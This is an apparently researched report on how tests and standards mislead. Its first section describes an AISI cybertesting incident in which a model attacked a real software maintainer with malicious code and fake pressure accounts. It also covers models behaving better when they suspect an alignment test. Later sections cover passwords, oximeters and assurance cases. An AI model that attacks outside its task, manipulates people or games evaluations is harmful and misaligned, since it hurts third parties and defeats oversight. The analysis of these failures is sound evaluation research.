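Some of the best evidence comes from an incident where a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and with some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine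 of these runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They restarted the task just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack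 in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the invalid reasons favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was "motivated reasoning", probably because training had rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they did not know enough about its training to confirm this.

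These experiments are strong evidence against tests that only ask a model what it would do. An auditor who relied on the answers would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the limits of its task, even though the model broke them.

### Why the newer models' results are hard to interpret

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also recorded how often each model wrote in its reasoning that the responses from its software tools were fabricated.

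| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Stated that tool responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, appear to have improved greatly. But they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. In replays of the original incident, the researchers found that models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack, so they could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's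 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training.

GPT-6 Astra's result of 32% could instead be too high, because a model that believes nobody is at risk may attack more readily than it would in real use. But the attacks were still outside its assigned task, and the July incident shows that a model can wrongly believe that nobody is at risk.

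Some arithmetic shows how much recognition can distort a result. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *a* its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and *b* its rate in the others:

observed rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose one model never recognises tests and attacks in 1% of them. Another recognises 95% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20% of the rest. It therefore also attacks in 1% of all tests (0.05 × 0.20). If neither model suspects a test in real use, the second will attack 20 times as often as the first.

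Counting only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion may not solve this, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test on its own in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share could be anywhere between the two figures.

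More runs don't solve the problem either. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, this result gives 95% confidence that its true rate in such tests was below about 1%. But the result is weak evidence about its rate in real use if it recognised most of the tests.

### METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods

Developers draw much broader conclusions from tests like these. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of that assessment, including that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

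Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

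This was a fairly light review of Anthropic's internal report, without the deeper access Anthropic has since given METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions. Their doubt about detection is the most important finding for anyone relying on such reports. If the doubt is justified, a reassuring report is little evidence of safety, like a certificate from an audit that passes most unsafe systems.

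The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. This resembles the cars whose emission controls worked fully only at certain temperatures. The manufacturer had made the cars perform in conditions like the test's, so the software didn't have to identify a test.

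### What the Code of Practice requires

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Standardised protocols make results easier to compare, as the fixed driving cycle did. They may also make tests easier to recognise, especially if descriptions of the tests end up in training data.

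The EU's code of practice for these models addresses the assumption much more openly than the old car rules did. Companies that sign it agree that their evaluations should be good evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. They must give the model tools and software similar to those it will have in use. They must also use up-to-date methods to reduce the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

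An assessor could hold a company to these commitments, but the code sets no limit on how often a model may recognise its tests before the results stop counting. One company could report a recognition rate of 80% and discount its results heavily, while another might not measure the rate. Under the code, companies are also supposed to leave a safety margin for errors in their evaluations, but they have little basis for choosing its size unless they measure recognition.

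The rules for high-risk systems require less. Under Article 9, a provider's testing "may" include real-world conditions, and such testing is also optional in the enquiry text of EN 18286. Omitting it matters little for hiring software that applies a fixed formula to each CV, but a language model might detect that a batch of invented CVs looks artificial and rank them more carefully than real ones. The provider could check whether the model can tell the difference by mixing invented CVs with real ones and asking it to pick out the invented ones.

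International guidance is at an early stage. In July 2026 a network of government institutes met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice for evaluations, according to AISI.

### From the road test to AI

The most direct equivalent of an on-road test is to observe a model in real use. OpenAI has searched its internal traffic for signs that its models believe they are in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76%. That is far below the 89% for GPT-6 Astra in AISI's scenarios, though the two figures come from different tasks and may use different definitions. When the behaviour being monitored is dangerous, the first failure that evaluators see in real use may already have hurt someone.

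Realistic tests are riskier with AI models than with cars, because a model that fails a realistic cybersecurity test can attack third parties, as in AISI's incident and the break-in at Hugging Face, while a car that fails an on-road test only adds a little pollution. AISI has since stopped routinely giving its agents internet access. This makes its tests safer, but a model without the real internet has more clues that it is being tested.

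Evaluators can instead make simulations more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) described test scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. In the same month, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, despite the institute's precautions. Realism is worth pursuing, but evaluators will have to recheck it for each new model.

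Regulators could also examine Volkswagen's software and question the engineers who wrote it. People had chosen to give that software a rule for recognising tests. An AI model may behave better in tests without anyone having chosen this, because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that resembled tests, and there may be no single piece of code to remove. A company could truthfully report that it had built no defeat device and still sell a model that behaves differently in use.

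A ban modelled on the one for cars would therefore have to cover the difference in behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. The provider would need to measure how often the model recognises its tests, compare its behaviour when it does and doesn't, and use those measurements to decide how far to discount a good result. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model states that its surroundings are simulated, since Mythos 5 also described a real person as simulated.

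## Password rules and pulse oximeters: why known errors stay in force

European legislators introduced the on-road emissions test about six years after the Commission's own researchers showed that the laboratory test was misleading. Some rules last much longer after their errors are known. Many organisations still make staff change their passwords every few months, although NIST, the US standards institute that did much to spread password rules, advised against this in 2017. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and hospitals still use ones that manufacturers may have tested on only two people with dark skin.

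### The password guidance of 2004

NIST published its guidance in June 2004 to help federal agencies identify people who log in over a network. Other organisations could use it voluntarily, and many governments and companies based their password policies on it. An appendix that estimates how hard a password is to guess barely changed in the 2006 reissue, *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006).

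The appendix gives each password a score in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. The first character is worth 4 bits and the next seven are worth 2 each, so an eight-character password starts with 18. It gains 6 bits if the system requires capital letters and symbols (a "composition rule") and another 6 if the system rejects words from a large dictionary, for a total of 30. In effect, Burr and colleagues assumed that a composition rule made a password 64 times harder to guess.

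They admitted that they had almost no data on real passwords, because system administrators were reluctant to share any, so they started from estimates of how predictable English text is. They called this "a big assumption" and their method "a very rough rule of thumb". They also expected people to satisfy composition rules in predictable ways, such as putting a capital letter at the start and a symbol at the end.

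Forced password changes are an older idea, and by 2010 they had been standard practice for more than 25 years, according to *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010). Press reports such as *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) attribute a 90-day rule to NIST's appendix, but in the appendix's own examples people change their passwords every two or ten years.

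The appendix gives little support for a 90-day rule, as one example shows. The system locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses, so an attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses over two years. Burr and colleagues considered a 30-bit password safe enough against about 65,000 guesses, which would take almost 30 years at six a day.

Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal in 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret." According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for data, found none and felt pressure to finish. Gizmodo adds that his research drew mostly on a white paper from the 1980s. Even so, Burr's appendix was more careful than many of the policies organisations based on it, which kept the rules but left out the warnings.

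### Guessing the new password from the old one

Forced changes are also meant to lock out an attacker who has already stolen a password. This works only if the attacker can't guess the new password from the old one. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test this on a large scale. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months, with at least one letter, one digit and one special character.

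The researchers unscrambled enough passwords to study 7,752 of the accounts. For each account, they gave a program an old password and had it try small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". The program found a later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. In 17% of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live login page.

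The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers couldn't unscramble, so it may contain too many weak passwords. But even if the program had failed on all the missing accounts, it would have succeeded on about 31% of the full 10,374. Forced changes do have some value, since they stopped this attack on most accounts. Zhang and colleagues could not measure whether the changes also led people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no comparable accounts without forced changes.

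They also ranked the accounts by NIST's own estimate of password strength. The program succeeded on 54% of the weakest fifth and 22% of the next fifth, but on 40% of the strongest. This may be because people who have made the effort to invent a complicated password are reluctant to do it again three months later.

### What changed after NIST reversed its advice

In June 2017 NIST told services that they "should not" impose composition rules or regular password changes, and should force a change only if there was evidence that someone had obtained the password. NIST explains in *NIST Special Publication 800-63* that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and then make small, predictable changes. According to the security blog Bentham's Gaze, the new advice largely followed British guidance from 2015.

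In July 2025, NIST's new edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) replaced "should not" with "shall not", so a service that forces regular password changes can no longer claim to follow it. Its appendix, *Strength of Passwords*, explains that someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to satisfy a composition rule with "Password1!". NIST now prefers long passwords, a limit on guesses, and a list of common passwords that the service rejects.

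The 2004 guidance already included the last of these, as the dictionary check. But when Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan tested 120 of the most popular English-language websites in 2022, three quarters did not reliably stop people from choosing very common passwords, while 45% still required particular types of characters. Many sites had kept the weaker part of the old advice and dropped the better part. An auditor can confirm a composition rule by looking at a settings page, but judging a list of banned passwords takes more work.

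Mandatory regular password changes have declined slowly. Germany's cybersecurity agency stopped recommending them in 2020. Three years later, Gerlitz and colleagues found that 45% of the roughly 80 companies they surveyed still required them. The researchers recruited participants through the agency's own newsletter, so the figure for all German companies could well be higher.

The first version of the payment card industry's security standard, from December 2004, required password changes every 90 days at companies that handle card data. Version 4.0, from 2022, still requires them unless a company asks for a second proof of identity or continuously analyses the security of its accounts. The standard also still requires passwords to contain both letters and numbers.

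### Two volunteers with dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or ear and uses the light that gets through to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Manufacturers test the device by having healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen and comparing its readings with the oxygen levels in samples of their arterial blood. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so the test is useful only if its results also hold for patients whose skin tones differ from the volunteers'.

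Researchers first reported problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Yet the 2017 edition of the international standard required readings from only ten people and set no requirement for skin tone, according to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had gone slightly further, recommending that at least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, be "darkly pigmented".

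Manufacturers had no clear definition of "dark skin". *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, by a commission of the journal Lancet Global Health, criticises the FDA for leaving the term to subjective judgment. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* compared a common visual scale with instrument measurements of skin colour and found that people classed as dark-skinned on the scale were often not classed that way by measurement. Some tests may therefore have included even fewer dark-skinned people than their reports stated.

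The measure of accuracy could also hide large errors in a small group of volunteers. It is the root mean square error, or the square root of the average squared error, and under the 2013 guidance it could be no more than 3 percentage points for most devices. Suppose the readings of eight lighter-skinned volunteers are right on average, with a typical scatter of 2 points, while those of two darker-skinned volunteers have the same scatter but are 3 points too high on average. The overall error is √((8 × 4 + 2 × 13) ÷ 10), or about 2.4 points, so the device passes even though the error for the two darker-skinned volunteers alone is 3.6 points.

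A manufacturer that did compare the groups would have learned little with only two people in one of them. If a device's average error varies between people by about 1.5 points, a comparison of two people with eight has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The FDA acknowledged that it did not recommend studies large enough to detect differences between groups, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*.

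Even this modest recommendation seems to have had limited effect. Researchers led by Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's published summaries of oximeter clearances for words about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance, Sleep Review reports. Some manufacturers may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it. Others treated the minimum as a target. For example, *Comparative analysis of signal accuracy of three SpO2 monitors* recruited 28 volunteers and designed enrolment to meet the FDA's figure.

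*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, published by Sjoding and colleagues in December 2020, used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. They looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which would normally reassure a doctor, and counted how often the true oxygen level was below 88%. At the University of Michigan, this happened in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In a second dataset, covering intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

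Race is a crude stand-in for skin tone, and only fairly ill patients have arterial blood samples taken, so these rates don't apply to everyone who uses an oximeter. But the records came from hospitals across the country, and the gap was large in both datasets.

### The slow replacement of the oximeter rules

The FDA warned the public about the problem in February 2021. It then held two expert panels, published a discussion paper and finally issued a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025.

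| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Dark skin | 2 people, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| Paired readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Largest difference in average error between groups | No limit | Under 1.5 points above 85% oxygen; under 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

The limit in the last row matters as much as the number of volunteers. If a quarter of 150 volunteers had readings 3 points too high, as in the earlier example, the overall error would be 2.5 points and the device would still pass on that measure. It would fail the new limit on differences between groups at oxygen levels above 85%. With at least 38 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would fall to about 0.7 points.

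Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency ranked the final version as a second-tier priority for the next fiscal year, which means it will publish it if resources permit.

The international standard changed first. The new edition came out on 10 April 2026 and the 2017 edition has been withdrawn, according to *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The table of contents published by DIN lists an annex on "pigmentation differential bias". *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* explains that the 2025 draft of this edition called for at least 24 volunteers, with six from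 the darkest skin tones and six from the lightest. This is a clear improvement, but on the same assumptions as before, the margin of error when comparing two groups of six is still about 1.9 points.

Some manufacturers have acted without waiting for the FDA. In July 2026 the agency cleared a Philips sensor with a reported error of 1.6 points across a range of skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). That figure still covers all groups together, though a low overall error leaves less room for a large difference between them. Hospitals that buy such sensors may keep using their older ones for years.

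### Why the old rules stayed in place

By the time NIST and the FDA acted, specialists had known about both problems for years. One reason for the delay is that rules refer to each other, so correcting one document doesn't correct all the others. In October 2024, seven years after NIST's reversal, the Pentagon issued a rule for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity. The rule uses a 2020 version of a different NIST document, which requires a minimum password complexity. NIST had already replaced that version in May 2024. The FDA created a similar problem in its draft on oximeters by telling manufacturers to follow a test procedure in the 2017 edition of the international standard.

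Oximeter errors can also pass into other rules that rely on oximeter readings. Sleep clinics commonly use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. In a study reported in *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), scoring based on oxygen levels identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. A better test for new oximeters won't correct scores that clinics have already recorded.

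Following an established rule also protects an organisation. If a company stops forcing password changes and then suffers a break-in, its customers' lawyers can point out that it dropped a common precaution, but few people will blame it for the weak passwords that result from keeping the rule. Some laws make this protection explicit. Ohio's 2018 data protection act gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The payment card standard can count towards this. The act also gives companies a year to adopt a revised version, so it can discourage them from abandoning a rule early but push them to change once the framework does.

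The main benefit oximeter makers get from following precedent is permission to sell. A manufacturer can get a new oximeter cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Pulse Oximeter 510(k) Map* (Chen, 2026), an article on a trade site, finds that all 726 clearances it counted relied on such a comparison. If the earlier device was less accurate on dark skin, a new one can have the same flaw and still count as equivalent.

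Cost helps explain why the old oximeter rules persist, but it explains less about password rules. Testing 150 volunteers costs far more than testing ten, and manufacturers and hospitals have already paid for thousands of devices under the old rules. An employer that stops forcing password changes, by contrast, mostly saves money. If 10,000 employees each spend five minutes on a change four times a year, they lose about 3,300 hours, roughly two people's annual work.

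Auditors probably matter more for passwords. Under the older versions of the card standard, an assessor checked whether the settings on a sample of computers forced a password change every 90 days. An assessor who knew this procedure could finish it in minutes and had little to gain from questioning it. Companies in the German survey said they kept forced changes mainly because some of their stakeholders still required them or because they believed the changes improved security. Some of those who believed this may not have heard or accepted the evidence against forced changes.

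Both rules also spread their harm over many people who could not see its cause. When a pulse oximeter gives a falsely reassuring reading, neither the patient nor the doctor has reason to suspect the device. The pattern appears only when someone compares readings with blood samples from many patients. People who had to change their passwords could see the nuisance, but employees have little power to object. In 2010, government and university websites tended to have stricter password rules than commercial ones, which can lose customers if logging in is too much trouble.

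### Edelman's theory of compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gives a more general explanation in *Working Law* (2016). She studied American civil rights law, which bans discrimination at work but leaves employers to decide how to comply. In her account, lawyers and personnel managers respond with visible measures, such as a written policy or a complaints procedure. Other employers copy these measures until they seem like ordinary good management. Judges then accept them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, without asking whether they reduce discrimination. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because organisations shape the law that is supposed to control them.

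The best evidence comes from a 2011 study by Edelman and colleagues of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to defer to such measures without examining whether they were adequate. The sample is unusual because most disputes end before a judge writes an opinion, but opinions are where judges explain what the law requires.

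In the early history of password rules, a common company practice became part of a regulator's idea of reasonable security, which fits the theory well. American law required companies to protect customers' data reasonably but did not specify much about how. Companies adopted regular password changes. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Twitter of poor security, partly because it had not enforced regular changes of administrators' passwords, for example every 90 days.

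The later history fits less well with the idea that the law simply follows organisations, which implies that companies would change first. In 2016 the FTC's chief technologist, Lorrie Cranor, publicly urged organisations to rethink forced password changes, citing the study by Zhang and colleagues. NIST reversed its advice the next year, while many companies kept requiring them.

Edelman's theory only partly fits the oximeter case. The theory concerns vague laws, but the FDA's 2013 guidance gave exact numbers and asked for more dark-skinned volunteers than the international standard did. The case resembles the theory in that the FDA kept clearing devices whose public summaries didn't mention skin colour, which suggests that it had come to accept the industry's usual evidence. But its reviewers may have seen more than the summaries contain, and the guidance was never mandatory.

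The AI Act is closer to the laws that Edelman studied. It requires "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight, and companies help write the standards that explain these words. If her theory holds, a training record and a stop button could come to count as effective oversight before anyone has measured whether overseers catch errors. The password and oximeter cases attracted attention because their errors lasted, so they can't show how often errors last.

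### How long each correction took

| | Forced password changes | Pulse oximeters |
|---|---|---|
| First published evidence | 1999 | Late 1980s |
| Large study of real users or patients | 2010 | 2020 |
| Official correction | 2017 | 2026 for the international standard; US guidance still a draft |
| First evidence to correction | 18 years | Nearly 40 years |
| Large study to correction | 7 years | A little over 5 years |
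| Practice since then | 45% of surveyed German companies still forced changes in 2023 | Devices tested under the old rules remain in use |

Adams and Sasse found that half of the 139 people who answered their questionnaire linked their passwords through a common element. This suggested that new passwords might be predictable, but no one measured how predictable they were until eleven years later. The equivalent delay for pulse oximeters was more than 30 years.

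Most of the delay in making the official corrections therefore came before the large studies. Both studies used records that institutions had already collected for other purposes, though Zhang and colleagues also needed a new method and months of computing. Hospitals had been storing oximeter readings alongside blood results for years before Sjoding and colleagues compared them.

The timing of the oximeter study may partly explain the faster response afterwards. The study appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors relied heavily on the devices and racial inequality was a prominent political issue. The same figures might have attracted much less attention in 2015.

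The time from correction to changed practice is harder to measure because it has no clear end. Nearly half of the surveyed companies had not followed the German agency's change three years later, and nearly half of the tested websites still had composition rules five years after NIST's reversal. For oximeters, this period has only just begun, since the new international edition is eight months old.

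The 2013 oximeter guidance could count as an earlier correction, which would shorten the first delay to about 25 years. But it may also have slowed the real correction. Once the FDA had asked for two dark-skinned volunteers, a manufacturer could report that it had tested its device on dark skin, and reviewers had less reason to ask whether two people were enough.

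## Writing out the argument behind a standard before it is adopted

The FDA's 2013 oximeter guidance protected patients only if a test on two people with dark skin could show that a device misreads dark skin. A statistician who saw that assumption written down could have checked it in minutes. A standards committee that writes down its assumptions while drafting can correct a clause before companies spend money complying with it.

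Every standard implies an argument that a product will be acceptable if its maker does certain things. The text usually lists those things but leaves out the argument. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, notes that standards essentially specify only the evidence a company has to produce.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has a desired property in a particular setting. If the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, many new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before regulators approve them.

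A very small case for the hiring software might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The version that employers use ranks applicants accurately |
| Evidence | Test results, an explanation of how the company chose the tests, and a record showing that it tested the version it sells |
| Reasoning | Why good results on these tests mean good rankings for real applicants |
| Context | The jobs and countries for which the company sells the software |
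| Assumption | The applicants in the tests resemble those who apply to employers |

An assumption here is a statement the argument relies on but does not defend. Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses boxes of different shapes joined by arrows. Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed written and tabular versions for people who find these diagrams hard to read. A committee can start with just a table.

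Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, breaks the overall argument for a system into four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions correctly describe the world.
3. If the assumptions hold, the specification meets the requirements.
4. If the assumptions hold, the finished system follows the specification.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the requirements, a harmonised standard is the specification, and the hiring software is the finished system. The Commission checks the standard and an assessor checks the software, but neither has to verify that the assumptions about the world are true, although both checks depend on those assumptions being true.

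### Reconstructing the argument for aircraft software

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, in December 2011. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Nobody had attributed a fatal airline accident to a software error in about two decades of using the previous edition, but that edition gave little or no reason for its objectives. Holloway points out in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that it is hard to predict whether a standard will keep working without knowing why it has worked so far.

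In September 2012 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to reconstruct the missing argument, in a project called Explicate '78. C. Michael Holloway of NASA began by studying the standard and its companion document, which contains 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale.

Holloway first tried to treat every objective as a claim but soon stopped, because some objectives worked better as evidence or background. Holloway next sorted the 71 objectives into 21 that belonged to the argument that the software is correct, 36 that affected how much confidence that argument deserved, and 14 that provided context. Holloway then wrote out the argument for Level D, the least critical software with any objectives, because its 26 objectives were easier for others to review.

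*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes three principles behind the finished reconstruction: staying close to the standard's wording, speculating as little as possible about its reasons, and completing the argument before judging it. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised early versions, and internal reviewers later found several minor omissions and inconsistencies.

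At Level D, the argument is that the software is acceptably safe because its detailed requirements reflect what the aircraft's designers asked for, and the code meets those requirements. This shows that the software is correct, but concluding that it is also safe requires assuming that the designers asked for everything safety requires. The reconstruction exposed several such assumptions.

| What DO-178C assumes | What happens if this is false |
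|---|---|
| A separate safety process has supplied every requirement needed for safety | Correct software can still be dangerous |
| That process has rated the software's criticality correctly | Developers may meet too few objectives |
| The project's records are complete and consistent | The evidence may not support the claims |
| People agree on what makes a requirement "accurate" | Nobody knows exactly what the developers have shown |
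| Standard software engineering practices work | Parts of the standard lose their justification |

Aviation specialists already knew that the standard relies on requirements set outside it, but Holloway and Graydon found that some of its critics seemed unaware of this. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 later showed how much that reliance matters. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Investigators criticised the quality of the code much less than what Boeing had designed it to do and how Boeing had assumed pilots would respond.

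The hardest part was finding out why the objectives were supposed to be sufficient. Often neither the standard nor its companion gave a reason, so the reconstruction could include only the claim that meeting the objectives was enough. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why.

The surviving explanations for the rules on test coverage are uneven. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* quotes the companion document as saying that the committee "deemed satisfactory" a rule for Level C that tests must run every statement in the program. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The document gives a real reason for this rule. The committee wanted to explore every logical expression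 fully but considered that impractical, so it compromised on a method that three aircraft programmes had used. For a decision with ten conditions, full exploration takes 1,024 tests, while the compromise can take as few as 11.

Holloway and Graydon concluded that the main arguments in DO-178C seem generally adequate. They could not judge many of the supporting arguments without details of an actual product, and they thought this supported the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. They also questioned whether engineers could keep assessing safety separately from software as the two became more closely connected. Their most useful finding for other committees is that reasons are "difficult, perhaps often impossible, to discern after the fact".

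### Publishing the reasons with the standard

John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, wanted standards bodies to do this work themselves. In *A Standard for Standards* (2012), he called public comment "ad hoc, ineffective" and proposed that independent experts review each standard from the start of drafting and be named in it, and that developers try it out before publication. In *Safety Standards* (2014), he added that a standard should be built around the properties that the products it covers are meant to have.

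Knight and a co-author later argued that every safety standard should have three parts: a goal stating the property conforming products will have, guidance on how to achieve it, and a rationale explaining why following the guidance should be enough. Without the rationale, they argued, a standard is needlessly hard to use, maintain and revise. Password rules support the point about revision, because an organisation that knew why it forced people to change passwords could have asked whether the reason still held as soon as Zhang and colleagues published their results.

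Some standards already include reasons for their requirements. *Human Spaceflight Standards Newsletter* (2021) explains that a short rationale can follow each requirement in NASA's human spaceflight standard. ISO 14971, the medical device standard whose method the AI committee followed, has an annex on the rationale for its requirements. CEN-CENELEC's draft of prEN 18228 has annexes on example hazards, fundamental rights and other subjects, but none is titled as a rationale for the requirements.

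A rationale helps much less if it contains only praise for the clause. Critics have nothing to check in "testing improves reliability", but "these tests reveal most of the errors that harm applicants" could turn out to be false. The companion to DO-178C had a rationale section, but Holloway could not recover many of the reasons from it.

### Six steps for a drafting committee

A committee could apply these lessons as follows:

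1. Write the top claim, a sentence stating what will be true of a product whose maker follows the standard. It should mention the people the law protects.
2. Attach each clause to the top claim by completing the sentence "This helps because...". If nobody can complete it, the committee should delete the clause or find out what it is for.
3. List the assumptions, using the same test as for a law: would the clause still protect anyone if the statement were false?
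4. Name what would defeat each assumption. Rushby uses "defeater" for a reason an argument might fail, much as a hazard is a reason a system might. It should be something a person could find, such as "recruiters catch fewer than half of planted errors".
5. Assign someone other than the clause's author to look for each defeater and report back before the vote.
6. Publish the result with the draft, including any defeaters that nobody had time to look for.

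The last step would change what outsiders can contribute to a public enquiry. At present, a psychologist who doubts a clause on human oversight first has to work out the assumptions behind it. If they could read the argument, they could go straight to the evidence.

### The clause on foreseeable misuse

Clause 6.2 of CEN-CENELEC's draft implements Article 9's duty to identify risks. It covers the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, the system characteristics that affect risk, and the hazards.

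The committee might write this top claim: "A system whose provider follows this standard does not expose people to unacceptable risks to their health, safety or fundamental rights." Clause 6.2 supports this claim because a provider can deliberately reduce only the risks it has identified. Holloway and Graydon use a very similar argument to explain what an assumption is. Engineers may show that they have eliminated every hazard they identified, but this makes the system safe only if they identified every credible hazard.

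For the hiring company's products, the clause seems to need at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | What would defeat it | Who could look |
|---|---|---|
| Employers mostly use the system for its stated purpose | Usage records that show many of them using it for something else | Trade unions and employers' groups |
| The provider can foresee most harmful misuses | Harm from similar systems that their providers had not foreseen | University researchers |
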